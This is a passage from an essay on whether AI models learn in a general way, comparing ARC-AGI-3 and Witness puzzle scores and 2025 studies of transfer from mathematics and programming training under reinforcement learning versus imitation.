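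The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Guanghan Ning tested Claude Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 had scored 30%, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. On Witness, it tied with Fable 5 and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common game mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results fitted the explanation that Opus 5 had been trained on similar games.

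Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less. Both could be right, because a model that gains a lot on the kind of game its developers probably prepared it for, and a little on other games, has learned something general and something specific to the format.

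The cleanest test of learning would count only models that finished training before anyone but the test's makers had seen its format. By that standard, the March ARC-AGI-3 scores are better evidence than the November ones, because developers had less time to prepare. But the March harness prevented models from remembering their reasoning. No published ARC-AGI-3 score combines an unfamiliar format with fair conditions, so we don't know how much of the rise from 0.5% to 100% came from a better ability to learn.

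### Training in one subject and testing in others

Training experiments can separate the two possibilities more directly. If a model's results depend on a shared capacity, training in one subject that improves this capacity should also improve results in many others. If the model has many separate skills, the gains should stay in the subject it trained on. If the skills overlap, as Thomson's elements do, gains in other subjects should be largest in those that have the most in common with the trained subject.

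*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that anyone can download, all with strong mathematics results. The tests covered other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation. It compared the models using an index that divides a model's relative gain on the other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. For example, if a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 (a gain of 50%) and its programming score rises from 50 to 55 (10%), its index for programming is 0.2, or 20%.

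Gains carried over to other subjects in some models but not in others. Because existing models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Versions trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, also improved in other subjects, while versions trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other things. Training on the same subject can therefore produce broad or narrow gains, depending on the training method.

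Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found a similar difference in 2025 when they changed the rules of a task after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. It trained with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, and then had to play with them worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, it trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right. The percentages show its success under the changed rules:

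| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Imitation taught the model a routine that failed when the rules changed. Reinforcement learning improved its performance under the new rules, although the gain in the card game was small. This is near transfer, since both versions of each task are nearly the same.

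Transfer from programming to mathematics is a somewhat bigger step. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained models by having them invent and solve small programming puzzles, with no mathematics problems. Two models' average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. Other models trained on programming with reinforcement learning gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Here, too, the training method seems to have mattered more than the subject they trained on.

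These gains look much larger than the far transfer psychologists have found in people, which is close to zero. But the models had already been trained on enormous amounts of mathematics. A few weeks of programming practice might have taught them to use that knowledge better, for instance by checking intermediate steps, without giving them any new mathematical ability. Similarly, a person who knows the mathematics but rushes through exams could gain from any lesson in working carefully.

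Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in 2025. They assembled 92,000 training problems from six areas and tested how far reinforcement learning in one area improved performance in the others. Models easily improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text they first learn from, when trained in other areas. Their performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that text, improved substantially only with training in the same area.

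Training in one area helped the models with mathematics and science, which suggests that their skills are not entirely separate. But it did not help with logic puzzles, which is evidence against a strong shared capacity. The results best fit overlapping skills, with the amount of overlap depending on what a model already knows. These were all relatively small models from 2025, and larger ones may transfer more of what they learn.

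In AI systems, as in people, weak transfer doesn't rule out the ability to learn many unrelated things one at a time. The experiments would also be more informative if the target subjects were newly invented, so that no model's original training could have included them.

### Uneven performance

AI researchers often call current models "jagged" because they can do some very difficult things and fail at easy ones. In the results from *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. The same unevenness appears within the ARC series, where models with similar scores on the puzzles can differ enormously on the games:

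| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

If the puzzles and the games both measured a single ability to deal with new problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small should have similar scores on the games. The squared scoring exaggerates the gap, and ARC Prize may have used different harnesses, but these are unlikely to explain a 70-point difference. The games require exploration, which the puzzles don't, and some developers may have prepared their models for games while others prepared them only for puzzles.

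The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that models can automate work where they know enough about the subject and something can check their answers exactly. On this view, models improved first at programming and mathematics because computers can run a program and verify a proof. The paper also argues that models seem uneven across subjects because their reasoning depends on training in each one, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge".

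The claim about models fits the results of Cheng and colleagues reasonably well, but the claim about people is too strong. Human reasoning also depends on familiar content, though it may do so less than models' reasoning does. People do far better on Wason's card puzzle when it is about under-age drinking, and on Dubey and colleagues' video game when the objects look familiar.

Uneven performance across tasks doesn't by itself show that a model lacks a shared capacity. The model may have had more training in some subjects, just as a surgeon who can't cook has probably spent more time on surgery. To find out whether a model learns unevenly, researchers would have to compare subjects in which it had equal amounts of training, but companies rarely publish those amounts. The test itself can also cause uneven results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed games that it could finish once it was able to remember its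 own reasoning.

Models may differ from people more in how well they remember what they learn than in how quickly they learn it. A person who spends an afternoon on the ARC games can come back a month later and do better. With the standard harness, a model's notes last only until the end of each game, and its score depends only on what it works out during that game. A model could get 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by learning every game from scratch and forgetting it afterwards. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and the later ARC scores are not evidence that newer models can retain what they learn.
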